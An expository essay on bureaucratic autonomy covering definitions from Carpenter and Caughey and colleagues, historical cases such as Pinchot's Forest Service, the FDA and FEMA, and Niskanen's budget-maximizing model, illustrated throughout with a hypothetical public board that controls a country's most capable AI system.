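# Bureaucratic autonomy from reputation and from control of decisive AI

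## What it means for an agency to be autonomous

Bureaucratic autonomy is an agency's ability to pursue its own goals against the wishes of others, who cannot prevent, reverse or punish what it does. Political scientists have explained it in two main ways. Some agencies have such a good reputation among so many different groups that opposing them would hurt politicians politically. Others are the only supplier of a service and the only ones who know what it costs. An agency might also be autonomous because it controls an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody else in the country can match or do without.

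Suppose a legislature creates a public board by statute, the AI authority, to operate the country's most capable AI system. It gives the members long fixed terms so that no government can use the system against its rivals or share it with its friends. The board decides which ministries may use the system and on what conditions, and over the years the armed forces, the tax office and the country's network defenders come to rely on it. Then an election brings in a majority that wants to use the system differently, and the board disagrees. Elected officials could legally amend the statute, cut the budget or wait for the members' terms to run out. It is harder to say whether those powers would work against a body that controls something the officials need. The answer depends first on what autonomy is, which scholars dispute.

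### Delegation and discretion

Legislators and ministers delegate tasks to agencies because they lack the time and expertise to do the work themselves. Political scientists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a research brief from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, explains, for example, that infections would soar if a public health agency needed the legislature's approval for every step of vaccine delivery. But agents have goals of their own, and principals cannot watch everything they do. A principal who confirms every detail gains little from delegating, but an agent left unwatched is free to pursue its own ends, as a law text on Open Casebook explains.

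So principals keep some means of control. *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Bersch and Fukuyama 2023) lists five used in the United States: procedures an agency must follow before it acts, review after it acts, power over appointments and promotions, power to dismiss, and ad hoc intervention. Control of the budget can make these five effective.

Discretion is the leeway an agency has within these limits. Formal models often represent policies as points on a line. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 10 and two chambers of a legislature must agree to overturn an agency's decision. One chamber prefers 3 and the other prefers 7. If the agency chooses 5, the chambers will not agree on a change, because moving closer to 3 means moving further from 7. The agency can therefore choose any policy from 3 to 7, and an agency that prefers 9 will choose 7, the closest policy that the chambers will not overturn.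 Scholars call this range the zone of acceptance, and many treat its size as the measure of the agency's autonomy.

Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, find this picture too simple. Most such models let the principal only accept or veto a decision, leaving out delay, amendment and punishment. The models also assume that the principal designs the arrangement from nothing, so the principal must have granted any freedom the agent has. Real legislatures seldom start from nothing. Daniel Carpenter, in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a reply to a critic, cites a count of American delegations between 1947 and 1992 in which 79 percent went to agencies that already existed. An existing agency can lobby over the terms of its next task.

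Autonomy is leeway that the principal cannot easily take back, unlike discretion, which the principal grants and can withdraw. Carpenter calls discretion "only a bare tendril of autonomy" because discretion belongs to a contract between politicians and an agency, whereas autonomy arises outside the contract. The AI authority would have only discretion when it was founded. By the time the legislature wrote a second statute for it, the board would be advising on the draft, and legislators might have no one else to ask what the system could do.

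### Carpenter's definition and an objection to it

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001), a history of American federal departments from the 1860s to the 1920s, gives the fullest account of how agencies get beyond discretion. It defines an autonomous agency as one that sustains a pattern of action that follows the agency's own wishes and "will not be checked or reversed by elected authorities, organized interests, or courts".

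Carpenter names three conditions an agency must meet to be autonomous. Its preferences must be distinct, so that they cannot be reduced to the wishes of a party, a politician or an interest group. It must have unusual organizational capacity, with the people and cohesion to try new policies and make them work. And it must have political legitimacy, meaning that a wide and varied set of citizens and politicians believe in its abilities and will support it. Carpenter writes that autonomy "lies less in fiat than in leverage", and the leverage comes from this belief in the agency's abilities. Politicians defer to the agency because they would lose support by opposing it. This happened when the chief forester Gifford Pinchot won control of the national forests over the objections of the Speaker of the House.

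Caughey and colleagues accept much of Carpenter's account as history but not as a definition. They mainly object that Carpenter confuses the conditions that help an agency become autonomous with autonomy itself. A reputation for unique competence among many groups may be an excellent way to gain autonomy, but it is not part of what the word means, just as training is not part of what it means to be fast. They also suspect that the three conditions suit American agencies of one period and would need changing elsewhere.

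They also object to requiring that an agency's preferences differ from those of politicians. Carpenter found that agencies can change what politicians want. If autonomy requires disagreement, an agency would lose its autonomy as soon as it persuaded every politician, which seems the wrong result.

Their own definition has two halves. One is independent goal formation. The agency must arrive at its aims by a process that *could* have led it to disagree with outsiders, whether or not it does, and its members must share those aims. The other half is policy capacity, for which the agency needs enough resources and a certain freedom from outside constraint. Outsiders can constrain an agency in three ways:

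- **Veto.** The agency cannot act without someone's assent. The AI authority wants a larger data center, say, and the legislature declines to pay for it.
- **Reversal.** The agency acts and someone undoes the action, as when a new statute overrides the board's rules on which ministries get access.
- **Punishment.** The action stands, but the agency or its staff pay for it through a smaller budget, lower salaries or lost jobs.

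The threat of punishment can constrain officials even if no punishment takes place, because they will avoid provoking it. Caughey and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree and as a property of the whole agency, not of its relations with one overseer. An agency that can defy the legislature but does what an industry tells it is not very autonomous in their sense. Nor would an AI authority be very autonomous if ministers could not command it but its private supplier of chips or software could. Gilardi and Maggetti's *The independence of regulatory authorities* takes a similar two-part view: to be autonomous, regulators must have interests and values of their own and be able to act on them.

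### Why the choice of definition matters for the AI authority

Suppose the AI authority has lost the public's trust. Newspapers attack it, no interest group defends it, and most legislators would like to rein it in, but they leave it alone because they fear what would happen to the country's defenses if the board withdrew its cooperation. Carpenter's definition requires legitimacy, so the authority is not autonomous, however freely it acts. Under the definition of Caughey and colleagues, it can be autonomous as long as the board forms its own aims and nobody can veto, reverse or punish what it does. Legitimacy is then one resource among several, along with money, staff and a broad legal mandate.

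The second definition is more useful for studying whether control of AI could free an agency from political control. Under the first, a body that held its position through fear could never count as autonomous, which would exclude the case that most needs examining. Carpenter can be read more generously, though. The short definition in the book's introduction requires only that politicians and organized interests defer to bureaucrats although they would prefer some other action, and frightened legislators do that. If the three conditions are a claim about what *caused* deference in the departments Carpenter studied, a feared and unpopular AI authority would be a possible counterexample to that claim rather than a contradiction in terms.

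Carpenter's book does not extend the claim to the military or the State Department, partly because the American president has greater constitutional authority in foreign policy, which makes the independence of those agencies "an altogether different matter". An AI authority whose system served intelligence and cyber defense would be close to the cases Carpenter excluded.

The broader definition also has a limit. Caughey and colleagues say that an agency achieves a policy only when the rest of the state enforces it and regards it as the legitimate law of the land. This excludes a board that simply seized control of a ministry's computers, but includes one that issued lawful rules that legislators disliked and were afraid to repeal.

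### Formal and actual autonomy

The AI authority's independence is written into its statute, which makes it easy to study. Verhoest, Peters and colleagues (2004), in *The study of organisational autonomy*, argued that earlier research had defined autonomy too narrowly, and they distinguished six types. Two concern the decisions an agency may take, and four concern its protection from interference. The right-hand column shows what each might look like in the AI authority's statute.

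| Type | Meaning | The AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial | The agency decides about staff and internal spending | The board hires engineers and sets their pay |
| Policy | The agency chooses its methods and outputs and, at the extreme, its goals | The board decides who uses the system and for what |
| Structural | Layers of supervision separate the agency from elected officials | Members serve fixed terms and answer to no minister |
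| Financial | The agency has secure revenue of its own and bears its own losses | User fees cover most of the running costs |
| Legal | The agency is a separate legal person, which discourages officials from interfering in its powers | The authority owns its data centers and signs its own contracts |
| Interventional | Officials cannot oversee or punish the agency after it acts | Ministers receive an annual report but cannot overrule a decision |

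A statute with all six would give the board formal autonomy, meaning independence written into law. Its actual autonomy can be smaller. Caughey and colleagues complain that lists like this one assume a state where everyone obeys the law. In Brazil, by their account, the legislature fixes shares of the budget for each function of government, but the president may release anything from none to all of an agency's allotted money, with almost no legal consequence. Carpenter's example is the American Interior Department, which had great formal powers over land and pensions but remained politically weak.

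An agency's actual autonomy can also exceed what the law provides. An agency with few legal protections may be hard to control because it has allies, or because nothing else can do its work. For the AI authority, this second kind of gap matters more. A legislature could quickly repeal every protection in the table, but if the ministries still could not work without the system, and only the board's staff could run it, the board might keep most of its freedom.

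### Telling obedience from freedom

Even actual autonomy is hard to observe. If no minister overrules the AI authority and no committee cuts its funds for ten years, the board may be doing as it likes, or it may be doing exactly what its overseers want, which gives them no reason to intervene. The two cases look the same from outside, a problem political scientists call observational equivalence. In the model with two chambers, an agency that chooses 5 because it prefers 5 and an agency that chooses 5 to please its overseers will have the same record of never being overruled.

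*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that congressional hearings and sanctions are a "club behind the door". The better the threat works, the less often anyone has to carry it out, so the rarity of hearings does not prove, as some writers had claimed, that American regulators were out of control. *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion* (Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast, 1989) uses a formal model to show that bureaucrats could be the only people visibly making policy even when the preferences of elected officials entirely determined it.

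To tell the two apart, Weingast and Moran studied what happened at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when its overseers' views changed. The FTC enforces American consumer protection and antitrust law, and in the late 1970s many considered it a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran measured the views of the senators who oversaw it by their ratings from a liberal advocacy group, Americans for Democratic Action. Between 1964 and 1976, the higher the ratings on the oversight subcommittee, the larger the share of cases the FTC brought under the consumer law then in favor, and the smaller the share under an older law protecting small businesses. After the 1976 election the subcommittee's membership turned over almost completely. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran interpreted the clash of 1979 that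 followed as a new committee undoing the old one's policy, with the FTC, which had until then done as its overseers wished, caught in between.

The test is clever but, as they concede, one agency's caseload is a narrow base for it. Caughey and colleagues add that tests of this type work only for issues that reach public controversy, so they miss quiet intimidation. They also point out that such tests take the politicians' preferences as given, although the agency may have helped shape them.

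Both reservations would apply to the AI authority. Much of its work would be secret, and legislators would form their opinions of the system largely from what the board told them. The strongest evidence of whether elected officials could still prevail would come when a new government gave the board an instruction it disliked. Until that happened, a record of harmony would be little evidence either way.

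### The case for some independence

None of this is a reason to remove agencies' autonomy. *In Defense of the Deep State* (Fukuyama 2024) argues that modern government cannot work without a great deal of delegation. An agency that politicians can control at will may also serve only those politicians, which is why the legislature in the example insulated the AI authority.

Some evidence comes from Brazil, whose federal agencies range from professional to incompetent. In *Calibrating autonomy*, Bersch and Fukuyama used a 2018 survey of more than 3,200 federal officials, about 60 percent of them political appointees. They asked separately about independence, meaning freedom from politicians and their appointees, and discretion, meaning freedom from detailed rules, a narrower sense than the one above. The more independent officials thought their agency was, the better they rated the quality of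 its work, and the relationship was roughly linear. With more discretion, the ratings rose and then fell. Officials saw harm in too few rules as well as too many, especially in agencies short of money and skilled staff. The results held after controlling for party membership, type of appointment, and the agency's size and budget.

These are officials' opinions of their own workplaces, and people who think well of an agency may be inclined to call it both independent and good. Bersch and Fukuyama call the evidence on discretion "initial". Still, the finding on independence gives a legislature some reason to keep ministers at a distance from the AI authority's daily decisions, and the finding on discretion gives it a reason to bind the board with rules. Neither finding covers the harder case of an agency whose autonomy the president cannot take back. The Brazilian survey compared agencies by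 how much room they had, and a president who can withhold an agency's entire budget can still take that room away.

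## Autonomy earned through reputation and coalitions

Some agencies have kept their freedom even when powerful politicians wanted to take it away. Carpenter studied how the US Department of Agriculture and the Post Office did this between the Civil War and the 1920s. The law gave neither much protection. Presidents appointed their heads, Congress controlled their money, and the parties treated many of their jobs as rewards for loyal supporters. In Carpenter's account, officials in both departments earned their autonomy over decades by doing something well and making sure many kinds of people knew it.

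### The mechanism

The process starts in the middle of the hierarchy. Department heads came and went with presidents, and clerks at the bottom had no programs to run. Bureau and division chiefs stayed longer, knew the work and could recruit talented people through their own professional circles. Page (2025) likewise argues in *Bureaucratic autonomy* that the history of state-building looks very different when historians study lower-level officials as well as those at the top.

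A chief with capable staff could start a small experimental program within the discretion the bureau already had. If the program worked, the chief publicized it. The people it served came to value it, and journalists and politicians came to believe that only the bureau could solve the problem. When the chief wanted a bigger program, these supporters pressed Congress for it. Success brought money and staff, which made the next success more likely.

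Carpenter stresses two features of a reputation that leads to autonomy. The first is uniqueness, because politicians can ignore an agency if they can easily get the same service or an equally good plan elsewhere. The second is support from many parts of society, so that no single party, class or interest group can speak for the agency's supporters.

The mix of a bureau's supporters affects whether legislators will oppose it. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators dislike a bureau's plan. If everyone who admires the bureau already votes for their opponents, the 60 can reject the plan and lose no votes. If the admirers include farmers, doctors and club members in every district, some of the 60 risk losing votes they now have. The plan passes with 51 votes if just 11 of them decide that opposing it is not worth the risk and vote for it, even though they may dislike it as much as before.

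### Forests, food and the mail

Carpenter's leading case is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture. In the early 1900s, Pinchot wanted the national forest reserves moved from the Interior Department to Agriculture, where the foresters worked, so that he could restrict grazing and charge users. Joseph Cannon, a Republican and later Speaker of the House, attacked the idea on the House floor and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud", and the House voted with him.

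Two years later, in 1905, it voted for the transfer. In those two years, Pinchot had used friends in science and the professions to persuade much of the press that no other body knew as much about forests as his bureau. The bureau had also assembled supporters with little else in common: the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society, western ranchers, the National Board of Trade and the General Federation of Women's Clubs. Several members of the House Public Lands Committee who had applauded Cannon's speech changed sides.

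Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act did not mention. Western Republicans complained that an official was making law, and one politician objected that Pinchot was telling the people what to want when Congress was supposed to find out what they wanted. By then the Forest Service was mailing more than nine million circulars a year. Some of the ranching interests that had to pay the fees had helped Pinchot win, so the bureau had gained some freedom from its allies as well as its opponents.

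President Theodore Roosevelt's support for Pinchot was not enough on its own to secure the transfer, since Roosevelt was already president when the House rejected it. His landslide victory in November 1904 may have moved some votes, and there is no way to separate that effect from the effect of Pinchot's campaign in this case. The forests stayed with the Department of Agriculture after President William Howard Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910, which is better evidence that the autonomy belonged to the bureau.

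Harvey Wiley, who ran the same department's Chemistry Bureau, assembled a larger coalition. He spent twenty years campaigning for a national law against adulterated food and medicine. Republican Congresses voted it down in the 1890s, but by 1906 more than one hundred organizations supported it, among them the American Medical Association, the Grange (a farmers' association) and the Women's Christian Temperance Union. Wiley and other officials wrote much of that year's Pure Food and Drugs Act. After it passed, the same groups fought off attempts to narrow the department's powers.

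The Post Office started from a weaker position. It had more patronage jobs than the rest of the government combined, according to a history of rural mail from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, and it lost more than a million dollars a year in the 1880s. Officials had to reduce the deficit before Congress would trust them with new services. They also worked with moral reformers, who admired the department for keeping pornography and lotteries out of the mail. With this support, the department won rural delivery, postal savings banks and a parcel service.

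The Post Office also prevailed in a public conflict with elected politicians, a test that few agencies face. After 1905, Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use the department's feared anti-vice investigators against their political opponents, and postal officials refused.

### Why the Interior Department failed

The Interior Department had broad legal powers and a large clientele, but these were not enough to give it the most autonomy. It controlled vast public lands and, under an 1879 law, distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, with recipients in every state and social class. From 1902 it also had more than $100 million to spend at its own discretion on irrigating dry land in the West.

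It nevertheless had little say over its own programs. It ran pensions as congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, the main veterans' organization, wanted. Congress did not respond to its plans to centralize the pension system. Its irrigation service wasted so much money that within about a decade Congress put every project under outside review. It also lost control of the forests to Pinchot.

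Neither size nor scientific expertise explains autonomy in this comparison. The Department of Agriculture and the Post Office both had it, but Agriculture was one of the smallest departments and full of scientists, while the Post Office was one of the largest and had few. Interior's experience also shows that having millions of beneficiaries does not give a department a coalition. Pensioners had a party and a lobby to protect their payments, and neither needed a strong department.

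If a historian judges an agency's reputation partly by how politicians treated it, using that reputation to explain the treatment is circular. Carpenter guards against this by looking inside the departments, using more than fifty thousand pages of documents and records on more than seven thousand civil servants. This evidence makes his claims about capacity fairly secure. His claims about what politicians believed, and whether those beliefs changed their votes, are harder to establish, and critics have attacked them.

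### The dispute over rural mail

Carpenter credits postal officials with inventing and pushing through rural free delivery, which brought mail to farms whose owners had previously collected it from a village post office. The political scientist Samuel Kernell argued that Congress was in charge and had to push a reluctant department to act. He noted that John Wanamaker, the Postmaster General who first promoted the service, had made little progress by the time he left office in 1893 and complained that Congress was the department's real boss. Wanamaker's successor, Wilson Bissell, refused to spend the $10,000 that Congress had voted for a rural experiment. Congress doubled the sum, then doubled it again, until the department gave in and started the experiment in 1896.

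Kernell and Michael McDonald estimated how many new mail routes each congressional district received in the program's first years, given its recent elections. A Republican who had just taken a seat from a Democrat by a tiny margin and was running again could expect about 17 routes, while a Democrat who had just taken a seat from a Republican could expect one or two. This allocation served House Republicans about as well as if they had handed out the routes themselves.

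Carpenter replied in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* that Kernell had confused the order of events. Wanamaker's early experiments showed that rural delivery could pay for itself, and he then asked for $6 million. Congress refused, and Bissell thought $10,000 was too little to bother with. Carpenter also disputed Kernell's reading of farmers' petitions as a sign of steady public demand. He argued that Wanamaker's appeal in 1891 prompted the petitions and that their number grew rapidly only after 1898, when two postal officials began requiring a petition for a route. Carpenter did accept that spending stopped growing between 1908 and 1912 because Republicans by then had all the routes they wanted.

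Kernell shows that the majority party got what it wanted from the rural delivery program, and Carpenter shows that officials shaped the program and created much of the demand for it. Both can be true, since an official who lets legislators take credit for new routes may still gain more from the arrangement than they do. But rural delivery is weak evidence of autonomy, because it is hard to find a case where Congress wanted something else and gave way. In 1901, for instance, the department announced that it would close small post offices as routes replaced them. Carpenter sees Congress deferring to the department, while Kernell suspects that legislators were glad to let someone else take the blame. The forest transfer and the refusal to investigate Roosevelt's opponents are better evidence, because in both cases there is a record of politicians wanting a different outcome.

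### Four kinds of reputation

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) defines an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of different audiences. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022), a review of the research, describes four facets on which audiences judge an agency. The right-hand column applies them to the AI authority.

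| Facet | What audiences ask | What would help the AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | Does the agency get its job done, with enough vigor? | The system stops attacks on the power grid |
| Moral | Does it protect people and show compassion for those it affects? | The board refuses to help a minister spy on critics |
| Procedural | Did it follow fair and lawful procedures? | Ministries get access under published rules |
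| Technical | Are its methods and evidence sound? | Outside scientists can check its safety tests |

An agency cannot maximize all four, because improving one often damages another. If network defenders need the system tonight, the board must either skip its own access rules or help too late. Opening the safety tests to outside scientists might reveal to an enemy what the system can do. Generals may care most about speed, judges about procedure and engineers about evidence, so an agency has to decide which audiences it can risk disappointing.

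The European Food Safety Authority faced such a choice in the controversy over glyphosate, a weedkiller that some scientists and campaigners link to cancer. According to Rimkutė, its officials went well beyond their usual duties to answer critics but defended themselves mainly on scientific grounds. Its director argued that the agency's job was to advise on science and that representing people's values was the job of politicians. The agency was protecting the strongest part of its reputation, but it risked seeming indifferent to people who cared about the other parts.

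### The Food and Drug Administration as a hard case

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Wiley's bureau, is a test case for how far reputation explains an agency's power. In his later book about the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that its reputation is central to its influence. But the FDA also has what he calls gatekeeping power, which Pinchot's foresters lacked. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. A firm that thinks the FDA is slow and incompetent must still apply, and if it has other drugs awaiting review, it has good reason not to criticize the agency publicly.

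Reputation helps explain how the FDA got this veto. In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than one hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Around 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Public admiration led to more legal authority, which gave the agency new chances to earn admiration.

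Once the veto exists, though, companies obey it because they need an approval that only the FDA can give, not because the agency is esteemed. This looks more like material leverage, the power that comes from controlling something others need, so one agency can have power from both esteem and leverage at once.

Unlike the AI authority, the FDA has no leverage over the legislators who could change the law, because they don't need its approval for anything. It has leverage only over drug companies, and that leverage depends entirely on law. If Congress repealed the approval requirement, companies could sell their drugs the next day, whereas the AI authority would still have its system after a repeal.

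Even with its veto, the FDA has had to give way to its audiences. In the late 1980s AIDS activists accused it of letting patients die while it waited for perfect evidence. The careful science that had earned its technical reputation now looked like a moral failing to dying patients, and the agency opened faster routes to experimental drugs. A 1992 law let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return it committed to review deadlines.

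### How FEMA lost its standing

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gained a reputation and lost it within about fifteen years. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) describes its rise. President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging more than one hundred programs that answered to twenty congressional committees. Its staff came from civil defense, disaster relief and firefighting, and they agreed on little. A congressional committee called FEMA a "turkey farm", and by the early 1990s some members of Congress wanted to abolish it.

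James Lee Witt, who became FEMA's director in 1993, gave the agency the single mission of preparing for all hazards with the same basic skills, such as warning, evacuation and damage assessment. In practice, this meant concentrating on natural disasters. When Roberts interviewed 23 senior FEMA officials and emergency managers, all but one mentioned this approach without prompting. The agency responded faster, newspapers began to praise it, and President Bill Clinton called it the most popular agency in government.

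FEMA had no equivalent of the women's clubs and ranchers who had supported Pinchot, so Witt drew on the emergency management profession and befriended politicians, who like to take credit for fast help after a flood. Some of FEMA's popularity came from spending more. The Heritage Foundation's *FEMA and Federalism* counts 707 disaster declarations between 1993 and 2000, compared with 1,137 in the previous forty years. Roberts points out that Witt was also lucky, because no truly catastrophic disaster struck in those eight years.

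After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House and FEMA's new leaders planned to make terrorism the agency's priority, then backed down. Roberts credits FEMA's reputation for handling natural disasters. But that reputation did not keep the agency independent, and on March 1, 2003, the government folded it into the new Department of Homeland Security. This is a problem for any simple version of Carpenter's theory, because FEMA lost its independence before it lost its reputation. Its supporters were mostly politicians and individual disaster victims, and it had few organized groups to defend it when the politicians' priorities changed.

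Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied disasters, warned in *Using Organizations* (2005) that organizations are tools their masters can use for other ends, and gave FEMA as his example. The paper appeared in August 2005, the month Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The storm killed more than a thousand people. FEMA had taken most of a decade to build its reputation and lost it in days, as television viewers watched survivors wait for days without food or water. Its director, Michael Brown, who had little experience of disasters before joining the agency, resigned two weeks after the storm.

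In early 2006 *Redirecting FEMA Toward Success*, a report accompanying a House reform bill, recommended reuniting disaster preparation and response. Congress did so that autumn. The new law also barred the homeland security secretary from stripping FEMA of its main functions and required its head to have experience in emergency management. FEMA received more legal protection after its reputation collapsed than it had when it was popular. Congress wanted a disaster agency that worked, and it now had reason to distrust the people who had been running it.

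### Tests of how agencies and politicians respond

Historical cases like these leave room for doubt because scholars choose them knowing how they ended. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to measure reputation across many agencies, usually by coding newspaper coverage of them.

Boon, Wynen and colleagues (2024), in *A reputational perspective on structural reforms*, tested whether a good reputation protects agencies from being merged, split or abolished. They studied 14 agencies of the Flemish government in Belgium between 2000 and 2015. They trained a language model to detect when news coverage held an agency responsible for a good or bad outcome, and compared the results with a database of reforms. Good press made no difference to the likelihood of reform. Agencies with worse press were more likely to be reformed, up to a point beyond which the likelihood fell again.

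So bad press seems to put an agency at risk, but praise does not seem to protect it. That fits FEMA's absorption in 2003 but fits less well with research from Renmin University in China. *A good media reputation can save your job* (2022) summarizes that research as finding that media exposure and reputation are critical to an agency's survival. The Renmin researchers think coverage of almost any kind can help, since it shows that an agency has a public following. The Flemish sample is small, and favorable newspaper stories are a poor substitute for what Carpenter described. Pinchot's bureau also had organized supporters in the districts of hostile legislators.

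In *Responsive Change*, Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2016) studied how bad press affected the Australian government's main welfare agency in its work against benefit fraud. When an output was below its average level, bad press led the agency to produce more of it the following year. Bad press had no effect on outputs that were about average, and those above average tended to fall after it. An agency that was already doing a lot was likely to respond with public relations and consultations.

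Agencies also choose which criticism to answer. A study of Israel's banking regulator found that it tended to reply where its reputation was weak and stay silent where its reputation was strong. Rimkutė also describes research on American agencies' economic forecasts, which found that stable agencies tended to resist political pressure for convenient numbers, while less stable ones tended to give in. The forecasting research is some of the best evidence for Carpenter's view, because the politicians and the agencies' professional audiences wanted different things.

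The AI authority could expect critical press coverage whatever it did, because a board that decides which ministries may use a powerful system would often have to refuse them. Verhoest, Boon and colleagues (2021), in *How does organizational task matter for the reputation of public agencies?*, followed media coverage of 40 Danish and Flemish agencies over ten years. Regulators, which tell people what they may not do, attracted more criticism than agencies that provide services.

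### Control through the audience

An agency that owes its autonomy to its reputation has to maintain that reputation. Pinchot could defy the Speaker only while scientists, club members and ranchers thought well of the Forest Service, so their opinion limited what the bureau could do even when Congress did not. Politicians who want to regain control can weaken this support by publicizing failures, funding a rival supplier so that the agency is no longer unique, or offering one of its allies a better deal. Groups that feel mistreated can complain to legislators, who then have a reason to act and some political cover.

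This check is slow and depends on what people can see. FEMA's weaknesses were growing before 2005, but most of the public learned of them when New Orleans flooded. A strong reputation can delay discovery. Rimkutė quotes a warning from Anthony Bertelli and Madalina Busuioc that agencies can use their reputations to deflect oversight and hide failures, at least for a time. The audiences are also not the same as the voters. The groups that rewarded the Post Office for its campaign against vice included few of the people whose mail it seized.

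The check also works only if politicians were holding back because they feared the agency's supporters. A scandal would free legislators to act against an AI authority they had tolerated because it was popular, but not one they had tolerated because the armed forces could not operate without its system.

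## The budget-maximizing bureau

An agency nobody admires can still get what it wants if it is the only supplier of a service and the only one that knows what the service costs. The American economist William Niskanen built a simple model of this situation in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He was a defense analyst at the time, and the armed services were his purest example.

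### An all-or-nothing offer

Niskanen defines a bureau as a nonprofit organization funded at least partly by a regular grant. It promises a year's output for a single sum, rather than selling each unit separately as a bakery sells loaves. The legislature or committee that pays for this output is called the bureau's sponsor.

Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. He argued that salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all grow with the budget, and that even an official who cares only about the public good needs money to serve it. In his model, the budget must cover the cost of the output the bureau promises.

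The sponsor knows what each level of output is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what each level costs. The bureau's head can therefore find the largest output that the sponsor would rather pay for than do without, and present it as the only sensible choice. As the economist David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau exaggerates the cost of every smaller output until none looks worth buying. In the basic model, the sponsor accepts or refuses the proposal without investigating or making a counteroffer.

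### The equilibrium in Niskanen's figures

In Niskanen's example, a bureau produces Q units of output. Its sponsor values one more unit at 200 − Q, so the first unit is worth about 200 and the hundredth about 100. The average cost of a unit is 75 + 0.25Q, which rises as the bureau buys more labor and materials.

A competitive industry would expand until the price buyers will pay equals the cost:

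200 − Q = 75 + 0.25Q

The solution is 100 units at a price of 100 each, or 10,000 in all. The total value of Q units, the sum of each unit's value, is 200Q − 0.5Q², which comes to 15,000 for 100 units. The sponsor's consumer surplus, the value it receives minus what it pays, is therefore 5,000.

A bureau that makes an all-or-nothing offer can charge the sponsor the full value. To get the largest budget, its head raises output until the full value only just covers the total cost:

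200Q − 0.5Q² = 75Q + 0.25Q²

Dividing both sides by Q gives 125 = 0.75Q, so the bureau produces 166.7 units on a budget of 19,444. Compared with the competitive result, the extra 66.7 units add 9,444 to the cost but only 4,444 to the value, which eliminates the sponsor's surplus of 5,000. The last unit adds 158 to the cost and is worth 33.

An auditor would find no waste in this bureau, because it makes every unit as cheaply as it can. It simply makes too many.

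The result is different if costs are low. Suppose each unit costs a flat 60. The two-hundredth unit is worth nothing to the sponsor, so the most it will ever pay is 20,000, for 200 units. Those units cost 12,000, which leaves the bureau with 8,000 to spare. Niskanen called this surplus "fat" and pointed out that a bureau in this position has no reason to reveal its lowest possible cost or even to find out what it is.

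### Where the bureau's power lies

The bureau's power depends on its monopoly and on the sponsor not knowing its costs. If the sponsor learned that 100 units cost 10,000, it could offer exactly 10,000 for them. A bureau head who wants a large budget would accept, since 10,000 is better than nothing.

A rival supplier would have a similar effect. If the sponsor could buy the same service elsewhere at 100 a unit, it could refuse the bureau's offer and still gain 5,000. The bureau would have to leave the sponsor at least that much, and the largest output that does so in Niskanen's figures is 100 units. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen (1975) later made the general point that a bureau can take only the part of the surplus that the sponsor could not get from another supplier, or from the same bureau under new managers.

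How much the bureau can take depends on the sponsor's refusal payoff, which is what the sponsor gets if it rejects the offer. In the basic model this payoff is zero, because a sponsor that refuses loses the service and keeps its money. The bureau can therefore take up to the full value of the service to the sponsor.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, built a model around this quantity. An official who wants the highest possible spending makes a proposal to voters, and the result depends on what happens if they reject it. Often the old budget continues. Suppose the sponsor bought 60 units for 5,400 last year, for a gain of 4,800, and would get the same deal again if it refused a new offer. The bureau can then ask for at most 106.7 units and a budget of 10,844.

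In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) admitted that his original model should have allowed for budget negotiations that start from an existing budget and not from zero. As a former budget official, he had known that they usually do.

### Sponsors who set the terms

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found Niskanen's model of the sponsor implausible. In that model, the sponsor tells the bureau the most it would pay for every level of output and then lets the bureau choose. Real legislatures make the final decision themselves, and they can decide what information a bureau must provide and which side must speak first.

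In Miller and Moe's model, a committee pays a flat price per unit. If the committee tells the bureau how many units it would order at each price, the bureau quotes the price that brings in the most money. With Niskanen's figures, that price is 100 a unit, so the committee orders 100 units and has a net gain of 5,000.

The committee does better if it hides its demand and makes the bureau first state how much it would supply at each possible price. The bureau's head no longer knows whether exaggerating costs would bring in more money or lose the order. The safest answer is the largest output that each price would cover, which reveals the bureau's true average costs. The committee then picks the output that suits it best, 83.3 units.

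The table compares these cases, using Niskanen's figures throughout.

| The sponsor's position | Output | Budget | Sponsor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one offer or gets nothing | 166.7 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Can fall back on last year's 60 units | 106.7 | 10,844 | 4,800 |
| Can buy elsewhere at 100 a unit | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Pays by the unit and reveals its demand | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
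| Pays by the unit and hides its demand | 83.3 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

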